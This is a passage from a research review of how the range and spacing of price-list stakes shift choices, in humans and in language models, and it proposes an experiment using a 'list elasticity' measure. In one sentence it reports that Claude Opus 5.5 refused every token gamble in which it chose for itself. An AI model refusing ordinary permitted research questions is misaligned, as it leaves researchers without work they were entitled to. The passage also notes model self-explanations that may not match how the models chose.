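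In a further response, André and De Langhe (2021) urged researchers to look for data that only the theory under test predicts. The acceptance rates don't meet this standard, because a person who accepts the better half of the offers would produce the same rates. But the rates do show that the range of amounts can change people's answers to an identical question.

### Comparing the rows that two lists share

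The two disputes suggest comparing answers to graded dilemmas only on rows that both lists contain. Lists A and B from the confidence dilemma share the stakes $100, $300, $500, $700 and $900. A respondent with a stable indifference point of $650 answers these five rows the same way on both lists, even though rounding produces different estimates from the two lists. The respondent who aims halfway towards the middle row has thresholds of $575 on list A and $775 on list B, and so breaks the confidence at $700 on list A but keeps it at $700 on list B, a difference that rounding cannot explain.

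Lapses also do not affect the comparison, as long as they are equally common on both lists. If the respondent with a stable preference lapses on 10% of rows, they break the confidence at $700 nine times in ten on either list. The same lapses do shift the estimates from counting rows.

Shared rows help detect a change in the switch point only if they are close to it. Lists A and C share only the $100, $300 and $900 rows, and the halfway respondent's threshold is $575 on list A and $475 on list C. This respondent keeps the confidence at $100 and $300 and breaks it at $900 on both lists, so comparing the shared rows would miss a real effect. Changing the $520 row on list C to $500 would reveal the effect without moving the list's middle row, because the respondent would keep the confidence at $500 on list A and break it on list C.

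If answers to a row that appears on both lists differ, the cause is still unclear. The $700 row is seventh on list A and fourth on list B, so the difference could come from its position or from the other stakes.

### Skewed prices and stated values

Some experiments avoid the problem of different questions by asking people to state a value directly. Stewart and colleagues describe one by Mazar and colleagues (2014), in which participants stated a reserve price, their limit for making the deal, before the researchers drew the sale price at random. The best strategy is to state your true value, whatever prices are possible, yet people stated higher amounts when more of the possible prices were high. In an earlier experiment by Birnbaum (1992), people who chose a gamble's value from a set of options also gave higher values when most of the options were large.

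Vlaev and colleagues (2009) ran a comparable experiment on span. When they doubled the range of prices from which they would draw the cost of avoiding a series of electric shocks, the amount people would pay doubled too. Few people know what avoiding a shock is worth to them, so they may have taken the prices as a guide. The same explanation could apply to Mazar's participants, and it may be relevant to moral dilemmas, where a respondent has no market price to consult.

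### Evidence for spacing and for span

The evidence that span changes human choices is stronger than the evidence for spacing, because it includes large differences on identical questions. Walasek and colleagues found such differences with coin flips, and Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre found them in two rows of their shortened lists. But shortening the list made little difference when the alternative was a sure amount.

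The largest comparison of identical choices under different spacings found a small effect, opposite in direction to what we would expect if people valued money by its rank among recent amounts. This is strong evidence against that idea. It is weaker evidence about a pull to the middle of a price list, because participants saw one pair at a time in random order, with no middle row to choose.

The compromise-effect experiment by Beauchamp and colleagues used ordered lists, but its estimates depend on a fitted model. Only the highest and lowest amounts are exactly the same in all five versions of the list. However, three versions offer a sure sum between $35.20 and $35.50 as the alternative to the same gamble, in the third, fourth or fifth row from the top. Comparing how many people took that sum in each version would test the effect of spacing almost without a model.

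## Language-model experiments that show options together or one at a time

No published experiment appears to have given a language model the same dilemma on lists that differ only in range or only in spacing. The closest controlled evidence comes from experiments that ask a model the same questions either in one prompt or in separate prompts, which changes how many of the other options it can see. These experiments can show whether the other options affect an answer, but not which feature of those options is responsible. Human experiments that compare a list with a single choice have the same limitation. The language-model experiments also use gambles, sums of money and consumer products rather than moral dilemmas.

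### Eleven sure amounts in one context or in eleven

Mikaelson and colleagues at Rethink Priorities tested whether irrelevant changes to a prompt alter a model's attitude to risk. They used the token gamble from the first section, with its 11 sure amounts from 5 to 15, and showed the model either all the amounts in the same context or each amount in a separate context. They also varied the order of the two options, the answer format and the wording of the prompt.

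The experiments covered 15 OpenAI models, spanning five generations from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, and four frontier models from different companies. The table gives the largest difference, in tokens, that each change made in a frontier model's certainty equivalent. The last two columns leave out the most extreme fifth of the variants.

| Model | Together or separately | Order of options | Answer format | 37 rewordings | 31 added sentences |
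|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.459 | 0.950 | 0.431 | 0.860 | 0.907 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 |

Showing the amounts together moved Claude Opus 5's switch point by almost one and a half rows of the list, more than any other change did. The figures are sizes of shifts, so a larger number means a less stable model. Opus 5 is therefore the least stable of the four models, although the text beside the figures describes it as the most stable.

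The table doesn't give the direction of the shift. In another part of the study, which used separate presentation, Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself. A shift of 1.459 from there would end at about 7.6, further from the middle row of 10, or at about 10.6, just past it. An upward shift would end at 10 if it started at about 8.5, which is possible because changing the order of the two options moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by almost a token. The result shows that the other rows can matter to a frontier model, but it isn't evidence for or against a pull to the middle.

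The three zeros aren't evidence against a pull towards 10 either. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash already switch between 9 and 10 tokens when they see each amount separately, so such a pull would barely move their switch points. Most frontier models also change from always gambling to always taking the sure amount within a single row. The estimate for such a model changes only when its threshold crosses a row, so a small pull would not show up.

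Data from Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, could not settle the question because the model refused every token gamble in which it was choosing for itself. The researchers left it out of their analysis.

### A middle row that equals the expected value

The early OpenAI models were closer to risk neutrality when they saw the sure amounts together than when they saw them separately. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that joint presentation makes it easier for a model to compute the gamble's expected value (its average payoff) and compare it with the sure amounts. They point out that asking the early models for written reasoning, which also makes the calculation easier, had the same effect. In later generations, the full-size models came close to risk neutrality overall. Their average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, where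 9.5 is the score of a model that always follows the expected value.

A pull towards the middle of the list could also explain the result, because the middle row of a list from 5 to 15 tokens equals the gamble's expected value, ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 tokens. Suppose a cautious model has an indifference point of 7.5. If seeing the whole list leads it to calculate the expected value, its switch point should rise towards 10. If it aims halfway between its indifference point and the middle row without calculating, it will switch at about 8.75, which would also look like a move towards risk neutrality. A risk-seeking model with an indifference point of 12 would come down towards 10 in both cases. This is an inference from the design, and the researchers do not discuss it.

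Random lapses also draw estimates towards the middle row. They could explain the early models' results only if those models made more mistakes when they saw all the amounts at once.

The effect of written reasoning is some evidence for the researchers' explanation, because reasoning about a single row doesn't reveal which row is in the middle of the list. The two explanations also imply different results when a model reasons about the whole list. If joint presentation works by making the calculation easier, it should add little when the model is already calculating in writing, but a pull to the middle could persist.

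However, every row states both payoffs and their chances, so a model can work out the expected value from any single row. The other rows add only more sure amounts. A later analysis in the same study suggests that the calculation was rarely the obstacle. Two other language models classified 13,538 answers in which a model had chosen the option with the lower expected value. These answers came from older and newer models given realistic scenarios and a token gamble with money attached. All but three of these models had stated an expected value in at least 93% of such answers, and the figure was rarely wrong. The older models more often chose against it because of details in the scenario. GPT-4o, the older OpenAI model in this analysis, was one of the three exceptions and stated an expected value in 52% of its answers, so easier arithmetic may still explain part of the shift in OpenAI's early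 models.

Every gamble in the benchmark has even odds, and the sure amounts are centred on its average payoff, so the middle of the list is always the gamble's expected value. A score of 0.5 therefore means both that a model switched halfway up the list and that it is risk neutral.

Outside the stability test, Mikaelson and colleagues present each row separately to stop the model from using the range as a reference. This prevents other rows in the prompt from influencing its choice. But every prompt still includes the payoffs 0 and 20, and their midpoint is also 10, so the model could still be drawn towards 10.

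Sure amounts from 7 to 17 tokens would have distinguished between the two explanations for the effect of joint presentation, because the middle row would be 12 while the expected value stayed at 10. A cautious model that had calculated the expected value would move its switch point up towards 10 and stop there, whereas one drawn to the middle row might go past 10.

The difference matters for moral dilemmas, which usually involve no calculation. If the early models shifted because the list helped them with arithmetic, their behaviour gives no reason to expect a similar shift when a model weighs keeping a secret against a stranger's loss. A tendency to switch near the middle of the list could affect both kinds of choice.

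### Scenarios that leave the rule open

Of the four frontier models, only Opus 5 changed its answers substantially, and it also departed most often from the expected value in the benchmark's realistic scenarios. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model's answers are stable when the prompt lets it settle on a single rule, whatever that rule is. A cautious rule, for example, can be as stable as following the expected value.

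The experiments compared two kinds of scenario in which models tended to be cautious. In the first, a bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Across all the prompt variations, the switch point in three of these scenarios moved by only 1% to 6% of the list's span. In the second, a bad outcome was simply a lower quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, and the prompt didn't state how much that mattered. The switch point in three of these scenarios moved by 15% to 24% of the span. For some scenarios, such as a decision about agricultural policy, most of the movement came from adding an instruction to maximise the quantity.

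On list A in the running example, 15% to 24% of the span would be about $120 to $190. The confidence dilemma resembles the second kind of scenario because it doesn't specify how much a broken confidence matters, so a model might be more sensitive to the other rows there than in the token gamble. This is speculative because the reported movements combine many changes to the prompt and don't isolate the effect of showing the options together.

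### Ratings of the same sums alone and together

In the money ratings that Marks and Vollberg collected, the exponent of the fitted curve rose when a model could see its earlier ratings, and rose further when it rated all the sums together. The researchers ran each condition 30 times with two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, which gave their ratings on a scale from −50 to +50. For gains, they fitted the curve

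*v*(*x*) = *βx*^*ρ*,

where *x* is the sum in pounds, *β* is the rating for £1, and the exponent *ρ* determines how quickly ratings grow. Doubling the sum multiplies the rating by 2^*ρ*. When *ρ* is 0.2, that adds only about 15% to the rating, and when *ρ* is 0.98, it almost doubles it.

The table shows what the change in the exponent means for Kimi K2.5, using the ratings that its fitted curves imply.

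| Presentation | *ρ* for gains | Rating for £0.20 | Rating for £2 | Rating for £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sum alone | 0.20 | 13 | 21 | 30 |
| With earlier ratings in view | 0.56 | 4 | 16 | 44 |
| All sums together | 0.96 | 1 | 9 | 50 |

The prompt that listed all the sums included an instruction to treat each one as "a separate, independent scenario". The instruction did not prevent the change, so a similar one at the top of a price list might not make a model answer each row on its own.

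Showing the options together also changed the answer from a single number to a numbered list, which could have encouraged the model to spread out its ratings. The condition with earlier ratings in view kept the single-number format, and the exponent still rose, though by less. The average for that condition hides large differences between runs of the same model. Some runs gave ratings nearly proportional to the sums, while others jumped almost straight to a high rating and stayed there. If choices vary in the same way, asking about a graded dilemma row by row in one conversation could give a different switch point each time.

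#### Range, rank and face value

Marks and Vollberg note that range-frequency theory predicts the general pattern of nearly proportional ratings for sums rated together. The theory combines an item's position in the range with its rank, and the spacing of their sums makes it possible to roughly separate the two. Half of the 20 gains were £2 or less. On a scale from −50 to +50 that covers all the gains and losses, a respondent would rate a £2 gain at about 24 if they used only rank, about 8 if they used only position in the range, and about 16 if they weighted the two equally.

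The fitted curve for Kimi K2.5 gives about 9, which suggests that rank had little effect. This differs from the usual human pattern, in which people give rank more weight when they see all the amounts together. By this calculation, crowding half the sums at the low end barely affected the model's joint ratings, while the highest sum received the highest possible rating. Stretching the range might therefore have changed the ratings more than respacing the sums, although the researchers tried neither.

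GPT-5 nano reached an exponent of 0.98 in a different way. In 25 of its 30 joint runs, it repeated the amount as its rating, rounded to a whole number. It rated a £12 gain at +12 and a £12 loss at −12, and left most of the scale unused. These ratings are proportional to the amounts but don't depend on their range or rank.

If the largest sum were £24 instead of £12, a model that fits its ratings to the range would lower its rating for £12 from 50 to about 25, while a model that repeats the amount would still answer 12. So nearly identical exponents don't show that a change of list would affect two models in the same way.

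#### The effect of a bounded scale

A scale that stops at 50 can distort the ratings. A model that has already given £2 a rating of 40 has little room left for £12, so the curve flattens. When the model sees all the sums at once, it can spread its ratings across the whole scale. To check for this distortion, Marks and Vollberg suggest repeating the task with a wider or unlimited scale and with a scale whose ends correspond to stated outcomes, but they did not run this check.

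They give two reasons to doubt that the scale explains everything. When models rated sums alone, most gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses, which a symmetrical scale would not produce. The ratings also changed similarly in a second experiment about share prices, where the exponents rose from 0.26–0.43 for price changes rated alone to 0.98–0.99 for price changes rated together. But the scale could still have affected how much the ratings changed. A price list doesn't have this problem, because each answer is a choice between two options.

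### Choices from the same two models

In the share-price experiment, the models also decided whether to buy shares that had equal chances of rising by one percentage or falling by another. GPT-5 nano made the same choices whether it saw the decisions together or separately. Kimi K2.5's ratings had changed greatly between the two conditions, but its choices hardly changed. In both, it bought at least 99.9% of the shares with a positive expected return and none of the others.

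Money ratings alone can't show how a switch point would move, partly because a choice depends on the value of both options. Suppose Kimi K2.5's ratings guided its choices, and that it rated keeping a confidence at 21, the same as its rating for a £2 gain considered alone. When all the sums appear together, its rating for £2 falls to 9. If its rating for keeping the confidence stays at 21, the sum with the same rating rises to almost £5. If that rating also falls to 9, the matching sum stays at £2.

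Choices did change in the first experiment, where the models chose between sure sums and gambles over gains, losses or both. The table, based on figures from Marks and Vollberg, shows how often each model took the gamble.

| Model and presentation | Gamble had the higher expected value | Gamble had the lower expected value | Equal expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, separate | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14% |
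| GPT-5 nano, earlier answers in view | 98.3% | 0.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5 nano, together | 99.1% | 0.2% | 44% |
| Kimi K2.5, separate | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38% |
| Kimi K2.5, earlier answers in view | 73.9% | 26.1% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5, together | 81.9% | 1.7% | 39% |

GPT-5 nano almost always followed the expected value when one option was better, so presentation mattered mainly when the options tied. In the token gamble, the options tie on the middle row, where the sure amount is 10 tokens. A model that gambles on that row and takes the sure amount at 11 has a certainty equivalent of 10.5, compared with 9.5 if it takes the sure 10. So joint presentation could move the certainty equivalent by a whole token by changing only how a model breaks this tie. Claude Opus 5's shift of 1.459 tokens is too large for tie-breaking alone to explain.

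Kimi K2.5 accepted fewer gambles when it saw the choices together, turning down more of the good ones as well as more of the bad ones. This fits poorly with the idea that seeing the options together generally brings a model closer to the expected value. When the model could see its earlier answers, it accepted more bad gambles and turned down more good ones. Those answers included choices as well as ratings, so the model may have been following the pattern of its earlier choices.

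The table shows that other questions in the context can alter choices as well as ratings, and that the change can differ between two models given the same task. The figures don't test for a pull to the middle, though. The gambles appeared in random order, and both options changed from one question to the next, so there was no fixed option and no middle row. The joint and history conditions also had half as many choices per run as the separate condition.

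### Cues on earlier questions

A larger experiment suggests that earlier questions can affect a choice even when researchers vary something other than the stakes of those questions. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between a standard product and a better but more expensive one, describing the purchase as either a treat or a routine replacement. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the prompt described the purchase as a treat.

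The researchers then put these cues on earlier items in the context and left the final question neutral. The earlier cues still shifted the final choice in the expected direction. The researchers propose that a model first decides what kind of purchase it is facing, and that the examples it has just seen influence this decision. If something similar happens in a graded dilemma, a model might treat the same dilemma as a minor matter of etiquette after a run of trivial losses and as an emergency after a run of ruinous ones. The range of stakes in a list could then move the switch point by suggesting a kind of situation, even if the model never compared the amounts. This is an inference, because the experiment changed the wording of the earlier items and did not test the range of their prices.

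The effect of a cue was largest when a model had no clear preference and shrank as its usual choice became more certain. In a price list, the other rows would therefore most influence choices in the rows near the indifference point, which determine the switch point. Sun and colleagues also found that larger models were not reliably less sensitive to context, and that written reasoning sometimes made models more sensitive to it.

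## Indirect evidence from language-model studies with a fixed set of stakes

Several studies have each measured trade-offs in language models using a single set of stakes, chosen for reasons unrelated to range effects. These studies show where models switch, how often the switch point lies beyond the last stake, and how easily other changes to a prompt move it. Their relevance to range effects depends partly on how much each prompt revealed about the other stakes.

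### Offers of money seen one at a time

Cedro and colleagues put one offer in each prompt and gave no hint of the others. They estimated 24 switch points, one for each of six models in each of four situations: an hour's wait for an appointment, a 5 km walk, an hour's delay to a food delivery, and an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance. Twenty-two were within the range of offers. The median was about €4, and 17 of the 22 were below the middle offers of about €10. None of the 22 was above €150, so no model switched near the midpoint of the range, about €500.

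These results show that where a list ends affects how many switch points fall within it, though they can't reflect a pull to the middle. If the offers had run from €1 to €100, five of the 24 switch points would have been off the list instead of two.

Both switch points outside the actual range belong to Mixtral 8x22B. Its published average price of €252.72 matches the average with those two points entered as €0.10 and €1,000, so nearly all of it comes from the highest offer. GPT-4o's average was €49.87. If the highest offer had been €100, the same choices would have given averages of about €28 for Mixtral and about €38 for GPT-4o, reversing their order. The researchers also averaged each model's rank across the four situations, a measure that depends less on the highest offer. By that measure, GPT-4o is the more expensive of the two.

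The exact amounts on a list can matter too. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 although they accepted similar sums. A short list of €1, €10, €100 and €1,000 could therefore produce a much higher switch point for these models than a list of €2, €20 and €200. Every model also refused or undervalued some offers that involved no inconvenience, such as €1,000 to wait zero minutes. If a researcher fixed the payment and varied the wait, starting the list at zero minutes could add a switch. Both oddities became less common when the models reasoned in writing before answering.

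#### The effect of wording

Cedro and colleagues also repeated the question about an hour's wait with ten changes to the prompt. The table gives the lowest and highest prices for five of the models.

| Model | Original prompt | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | Below €0.10 (written reasoning) | €1.19 (first person) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 (written reasoning, first person) | Above €1,000 (Chinese) |
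| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 (first person) | €10.88 (Dutch) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €0.55 (written reasoning) | Above €1,000 (Dutch, Chinese) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €5.94 (Chinese) | €29.99 (Dutch) |

Llama 3.3 70B's price was between €0.92 and €0.96 in every English version, but in Chinese it refused every offer up to €1,000. An accidental finding was that changing a single space in the prompt made Gemini 2.0 Flash refuse an offer it had accepted, even at the setting meant to remove randomness from its answers.

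This sensitivity matters for joint presentation because adding rows to a list also changes the text of the prompt. If the switch point differs between one short list and one long list, a change of wording alone might have moved it just as far.

### The same hotel prices in another currency

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between pairs of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel on a user's behalf. The rooms differed in features such as view, floor and club access. Room prices took five evenly spaced values from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, but each prompt showed only two rooms, and so at most two of these prices.

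This design has no row at which a language model switches. The researchers fitted a logit model to each language model's 240 choices and divided the weight on each feature by the weight on price. This gives the language model's willingness to pay for the feature, which is the extra price that would offset it. The researchers describe these figures as averages, not switching thresholds.

No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, which limits what these averages can mean. Llama 3.3 70B's estimated willingness to pay for club access was HK$1,874, more than any price difference it faced. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate rose to HK$92,562, almost 58 times the largest difference. Gemini's choices show that it strongly favoured rooms with club access, but the exact figure depends heavily on extending the fitted curve far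 beyond the prices offered.

The researchers then restated the prices in US dollars at a rate of 0.13, so HK$1,600 became $208 and HK$3,200 became $416. Most estimates were similar to the originals once converted back to Hong Kong dollars, and the researchers call the models "rather robust" to the change. However, GPT-4o's willingness to pay for club access became more extreme, and in one run Llama 3.3 70B's value for a higher floor turned negative.

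The numerical gap between neighbouring prices shrank from 400 to 52. If the model had taken the numerals at face value, price would have had less effect on its choices, and its willingness to pay would have risen almost eightfold after conversion. The similar results are evidence against that, but not against range effects, because a price's position in the range and its ratio to the other room's price are the same in both currencies. A model that judged prices only by comparison with each other would give similar results in both currencies, as would one with a stable value for each feature.

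The exceptions could have causes unrelated to the numerals. US dollars may suggest a different kind of traveller or a different price level. Presentation also affected the estimates. Swapping the order of the rooms raised GPT-4o's value for a harbour view from HK$116 to HK$365, and shortening the club's description lowered Llama 3.3 70B's value for the club from HK$1,874 to HK$864.

### Scales that state their own endpoints

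Some questions reveal the range even when a model sees one stake at a time. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, gave nine models a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. The stated goal was to maximise points, but choosing 3 also brought a momentary feeling of pain. A model could avoid the pain by choosing 2, which earned one point less.

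One version gave the pain a level from 1 to 10, and the other gave it one of eight verbal grades, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". The researchers tested each model 50 times at each level, in separate prompts. Every numerical prompt explained that 0 meant no pain and 10 meant the worst pain imaginable. A prompt that asked only about level 7 therefore still gave the model both ends of the scale, which was enough information to place 7 above the midpoint.

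The endpoints of a pain scale also define what its numbers mean. A pain of 7 would be much milder if the worst pain imaginable were 20 instead of 10, whereas a loss of $700 is the same whether a list ends at $900 or $1,700. If the top of the pain scale were relabelled from 10 to 20, a model with a stable aversion to pain should switch at twice the original number. A switch point that doubled with the range would therefore show consistency on the relabelled pain scale, but with dollars it would suggest a range effect. To test for a range effect with pain, a researcher would have to keep the meaning of 0 and 10 fixed and change only which levels appear together.

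#### Which models switched

On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was low and avoided that option when the pain was high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fitted chance of choosing 3 fell from 90% to 10% over about one and a half levels, compared with about three levels for the other two models. Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every level, so their switch points, if they had any, were below the lowest level on the list.

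With the verbal grades, which came without stated endpoints, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Command R+ clearly switched. The pattern was reversed in a second experiment that attached pleasure to choosing 2, where two models switched on the numerical scale and three on the verbal one. The results therefore don't consistently support the idea that stating the endpoints encourages a model to divide the scale into low and high parts.

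Verbal grades also make the order of the rows uncertain, and Keeling and colleagues suspect that the models did not rank the words as intended. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating", so without that last row the list would have shown a single switch. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in about three-quarters of runs at "extremely intense" and in fewer than a tenth at "excruciating".

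These are old models, but *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) later used the same prompts with Gemma-2-9B-it, a small model from Google. It reports that the model avoided the painful option almost completely at every intensity, whether the intensity was given in numbers or words. The model therefore had no switch point within the range for a range effect to move.

A model may give the same answer on every row and still be affected by the stakes. Bianco and Shiller could estimate the intensity of the pain from Gemma's internal activity, although some of that information may reflect the words in the prompt. They also measured the difference between the scores Gemma gave the answers "2" and "3" before it replied. A measure like this could detect an effect of the range even when the answers don't change.

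### Lists and menus shown whole

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, by Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), uses the lists most similar to those in the running example. They showed each of 12 models a complete list of eight choices between a sum in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier sum fell by one cent per row, from 20 cents to 13. The model had to name the first row where it would choose to wait.

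In the published transcripts, Qwen3 named row 5 once and row 4 once. A respondent switches at row 5 if each option gets half the rows, which Shubatt and Yang's theory predicts on average when a comparison is impossibly hard. However, other models' first answers were rows 2, 3, 6 and 7, so the models did not uniformly favour the middle. The instructions also slightly favoured central answers. Nobody has a reason to wait in row 1, where the later payment is the same 20 cents, and the model could not answer "never". That leaves rows 2 to 8, with row 5 at their centre.

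When asked about the change, Qwen3 replied that 4 and 5 were both common switching points in such tasks and that it had simulated a plausible human answer. DeepSeek, which had named row 7 and then row 5, called the task a classic experiment and gave a similar explanation. Both models may have recognised the questionnaire and recalled a typical response.

Those explanations are weak evidence about how the models chose. A model can give a reasonable explanation for an answer without having reached it that way, and asking why it had changed its mind invited such an explanation. DeepSeek's account also contains an arithmetic error, justifying row 7 by describing the increase from 14 to 20 cents as about 30%, when it is about 43%. Two answers from one model can suggest a mechanism but can't show how common it is.

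A model might recall that people often switch around row 5, or that they often wait for 20 cents once the earlier sum falls to 16. On this list, both memories lead to row 5. If the sums fell by two cents per row, from 20 to 6, the first memory would still lead to row 5, now worth 12 cents, while the second would lead to row 3, worth 16 cents. Only the first would make the switch point, in cents, depend on the list.

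#### Instructions that send a model to the ends

Mazyaki and colleagues mainly studied whether an instruction to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" would change the answers. They measured the difference in the discount factor, the value of a later payment as a fraction of the same payment made sooner. On their list, this difference could not exceed 0.33, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 Mini came close to that limit.

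These two models could move away from the middle of a list when prompted to. But a model told to be future-oriented may simply choose the most patient answer available. If so, the same instruction would produce a larger difference on a longer list.

The researchers compared two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, to random number generators because their answers were so scattered. If such a model's answers averaged near the middle, that would not be evidence that it prefers the middle.

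#### Insurance deductibles

A tendency to avoid extremes also appeared in an older study of insurance choices. In *Consumer Risk Preferences Elicitation from Large Language Models*, Liying Qiu, Param Vir Singh and Kannan Srinivasan asked GPT-4-turbo to predict which home insurance policies customers had chosen, using data on nearly 6,000 policies. The deductible, the part of a claim that the customer pays, ranged from $100 to $1,000. Miller describes the study for Carnegie Mellon University in *Doctoral Student Liying Qiu Studies AI, Consumer Behavior, and Market Dynamics*.

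Given several policies together, GPT-4-turbo often avoided the highest and lowest deductibles, whatever the underlying attitude to risk. Given only two, it made choices that revealed some measurable attitudes to risk, although these differed from people's. This fits Simonson's account of compromise, because a choice between two policies has no middle option.

Alternatively, the model may have learned that mid-range deductibles are popular. Its task was to predict what customers had bought, and its predictions matched the overall pattern of their choices best for these deductibles. It predicted individual customers' choices much less well, getting fewer than half right. A menu running from $500 to $2,000 would help to distinguish the explanations. The $500 deductible, which is near the middle of the original range, would become the lowest option. A model that avoids extremes would then tend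 to reject it, while one that had learned which amounts are popular might keep choosing it.

### What a second list would add

If a model answered each question separately, researchers can create a second list from its existing answers. Cedro and colleagues, for example, could discard every offer above €100 and refit their curves. Any change in the estimates would come only from the calculation, because the model's remaining answers would be the same.

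When a model has seen the whole list, the researcher has to ask again. Suppose a model's indifference point is *p*, the middle of the list is *m*, and the model aims a fraction *k* of the way from *p* to *m*. Its switch point is then

*s* = (1 − *k*)*p* + *km*.

A researcher can learn *s* and *m* from one list, but not *p* or *k*. When DeepSeek named row 7, it switched between 15 and 14 cents, or at about 14.5 cents, on a list whose middle was 16.5 cents. With no pull to the middle, its indifference point would also be 14.5 cents. If the pull had moved its switch point halfway from its indifference point to the middle, the indifference point would be 12.5 cents, which is below every amount on the list.

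Testing the same model on a second list with a different middle would solve this, provided that *p* and *k* stay the same. The difference between the two switch points, divided by the difference between the two middles, would then equal *k*. Testing more models on the same list would not help, because each model adds another unknown *p*.

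## An experiment that separates a pull to the middle from a stable preference

A second list can reveal a pull to the middle only if it moves the switch point farther than rounding and lapses could. The test below is a proposal, and its example results are invented. It uses the confidence dilemma, but a researcher could run it on any language model and any dilemma with a numerical stake.

### The procedure

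1. Choose about six dilemmas, and add a control question with an obvious answer, such as whether to give a charity $650 or *X* dollars.
2. Put a few widely spaced stakes to the model, one per prompt, to find roughly where it switches on each dilemma.
3. Multiply every stake on lists A, B and C by the same factor, so that this rough switch point falls between the middle rows of A and B.
4. Collect fresh answers to every row in separate presentation, and to all three lists in joint presentation, with the stakes rising and with the stakes falling.
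5. Simulate the answers of a model with a stable preference and the same rate of lapses.
6. Compare the real switch points with the simulated ones, and then compare the answers to the rows that the lists share.

The scaling matters because a pull to the middle has no effect on a model that already switches there. If the indifference point is $650, a pull lowers the switch point on list A, whose middle row is $500, and raises it on list B, whose middle row is $900. A general tendency to keep or break confidences would move both switch points in the same direction.

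List C needs its $520 and $684 rows changed to $500 and $700, which makes its rows $100, $132, $173, $228, $300, $395, $500, $700 and $900. The middle row is still $300, and all three lists now contain $100, $300, $500, $700 and $900, so the researcher can compare the same five choices across them.

The lists have 27 rows but only 17 different stakes, so separate presentation needs 17 prompts per dilemma, or 34 to cover both option orders. Joint presentation needs 12 prompts, one for each combination of three lists, two row orders and two option orders. With 50 answers to each of these 46 prompts, a dilemma takes 2,300 calls to the model.

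Row order matters only in joint presentation, where changing it can reveal a tendency to repeat the previous answer. A model with this tendency switches too late in either order, so it might keep the confidence until the stakes rise to $590, but break it until they fall to $530. Averaging the two switch points gives $560 and roughly cancels the effect.

Reversing the list leaves the same stake in the middle, so only shuffling the rows can show whether a model is drawn to the middle of the page or to the middle stake. Beauchamp and colleagues suggest random row order to weaken the compromise effect in people, though it would make the task harder for participants. If a model's pull to the middle stake remains after shuffling, row position is not the cause.

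#### Keeping the middle row away from an easy answer

Some moral dilemmas have the same problem as the token gamble, where the middle row is also the answer to a simple calculation. Suppose an assistant can make one person wait an extra 60 minutes to save another person *X* minutes. Simple arithmetic favours switching at 60. Multiplying the stakes by 0.08 gives middle rows of 40 minutes on list A and 72 on list B. A model that calculates would switch near 60 on both lists, while one drawn to the middle would move towards each list's middle row.

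The confidence dilemma contains no such calculation, but $500 may attract a model because it is a round number. Repeating the experiment with every stake 7% higher would put the middle rows at $535, $963 and $321.

### List elasticity

The test needs a measure that works for dollars, minutes or people helped. List elasticity, which is introduced here and is not a standard term in economics, is the percentage change in the switch point for a 1% change in the middle row's stake:

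list elasticity = ln(*s*₂/*s*₁) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the switch points on two lists and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the stakes in their middle rows. It is 0 if the switch point doesn't depend on the list and 1 if the switch point rises in proportion to the middle row.

Suppose that, in joint presentation, a model breaks the confidence on an average of 3.9 of the nine rows on list A and 5.55 on list B. Counting rows gives switch points of $560 and $690, so

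list elasticity = ln(690/560) / ln(900/500) = 0.209 / 0.588 ≈ 0.36.

This looks like a moderate pull to the middle, but even a respondent with no pull would rarely score exactly zero. The table gives the expected results for several respondents, calculated by the same row-counting method.

| Respondent | List A | List B | List C | Elasticity, A and B | Elasticity, A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
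| Stable at $650, no lapses | $650 | $600 | $592 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Stable at $650, 10% lapses | $620 | $660 | $513 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Stable at $590, no lapses | $550 | $600 | $592 | 0.15 | −0.14 |
| Stable at $590, 10% lapses | $540 | $660 | $513 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Aims halfway from $650 to the middle row, no lapses | $550 | $800 | $444 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

For a respondent with an indifference point of $650, rounding alone gives an elasticity of −0.14, and adding 10% lapses raises it to 0.11. The invented result of 0.36 is well above both. But if the indifference point is $590, the same lapses give 0.34, which leaves almost none of the 0.36 for a pull to the middle to explain. Presenting the $600 row separately can distinguish these cases, because a model would usually break the confidence there if its indifference point were $590 and keep it if it were $650.

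#### Simulating the baseline

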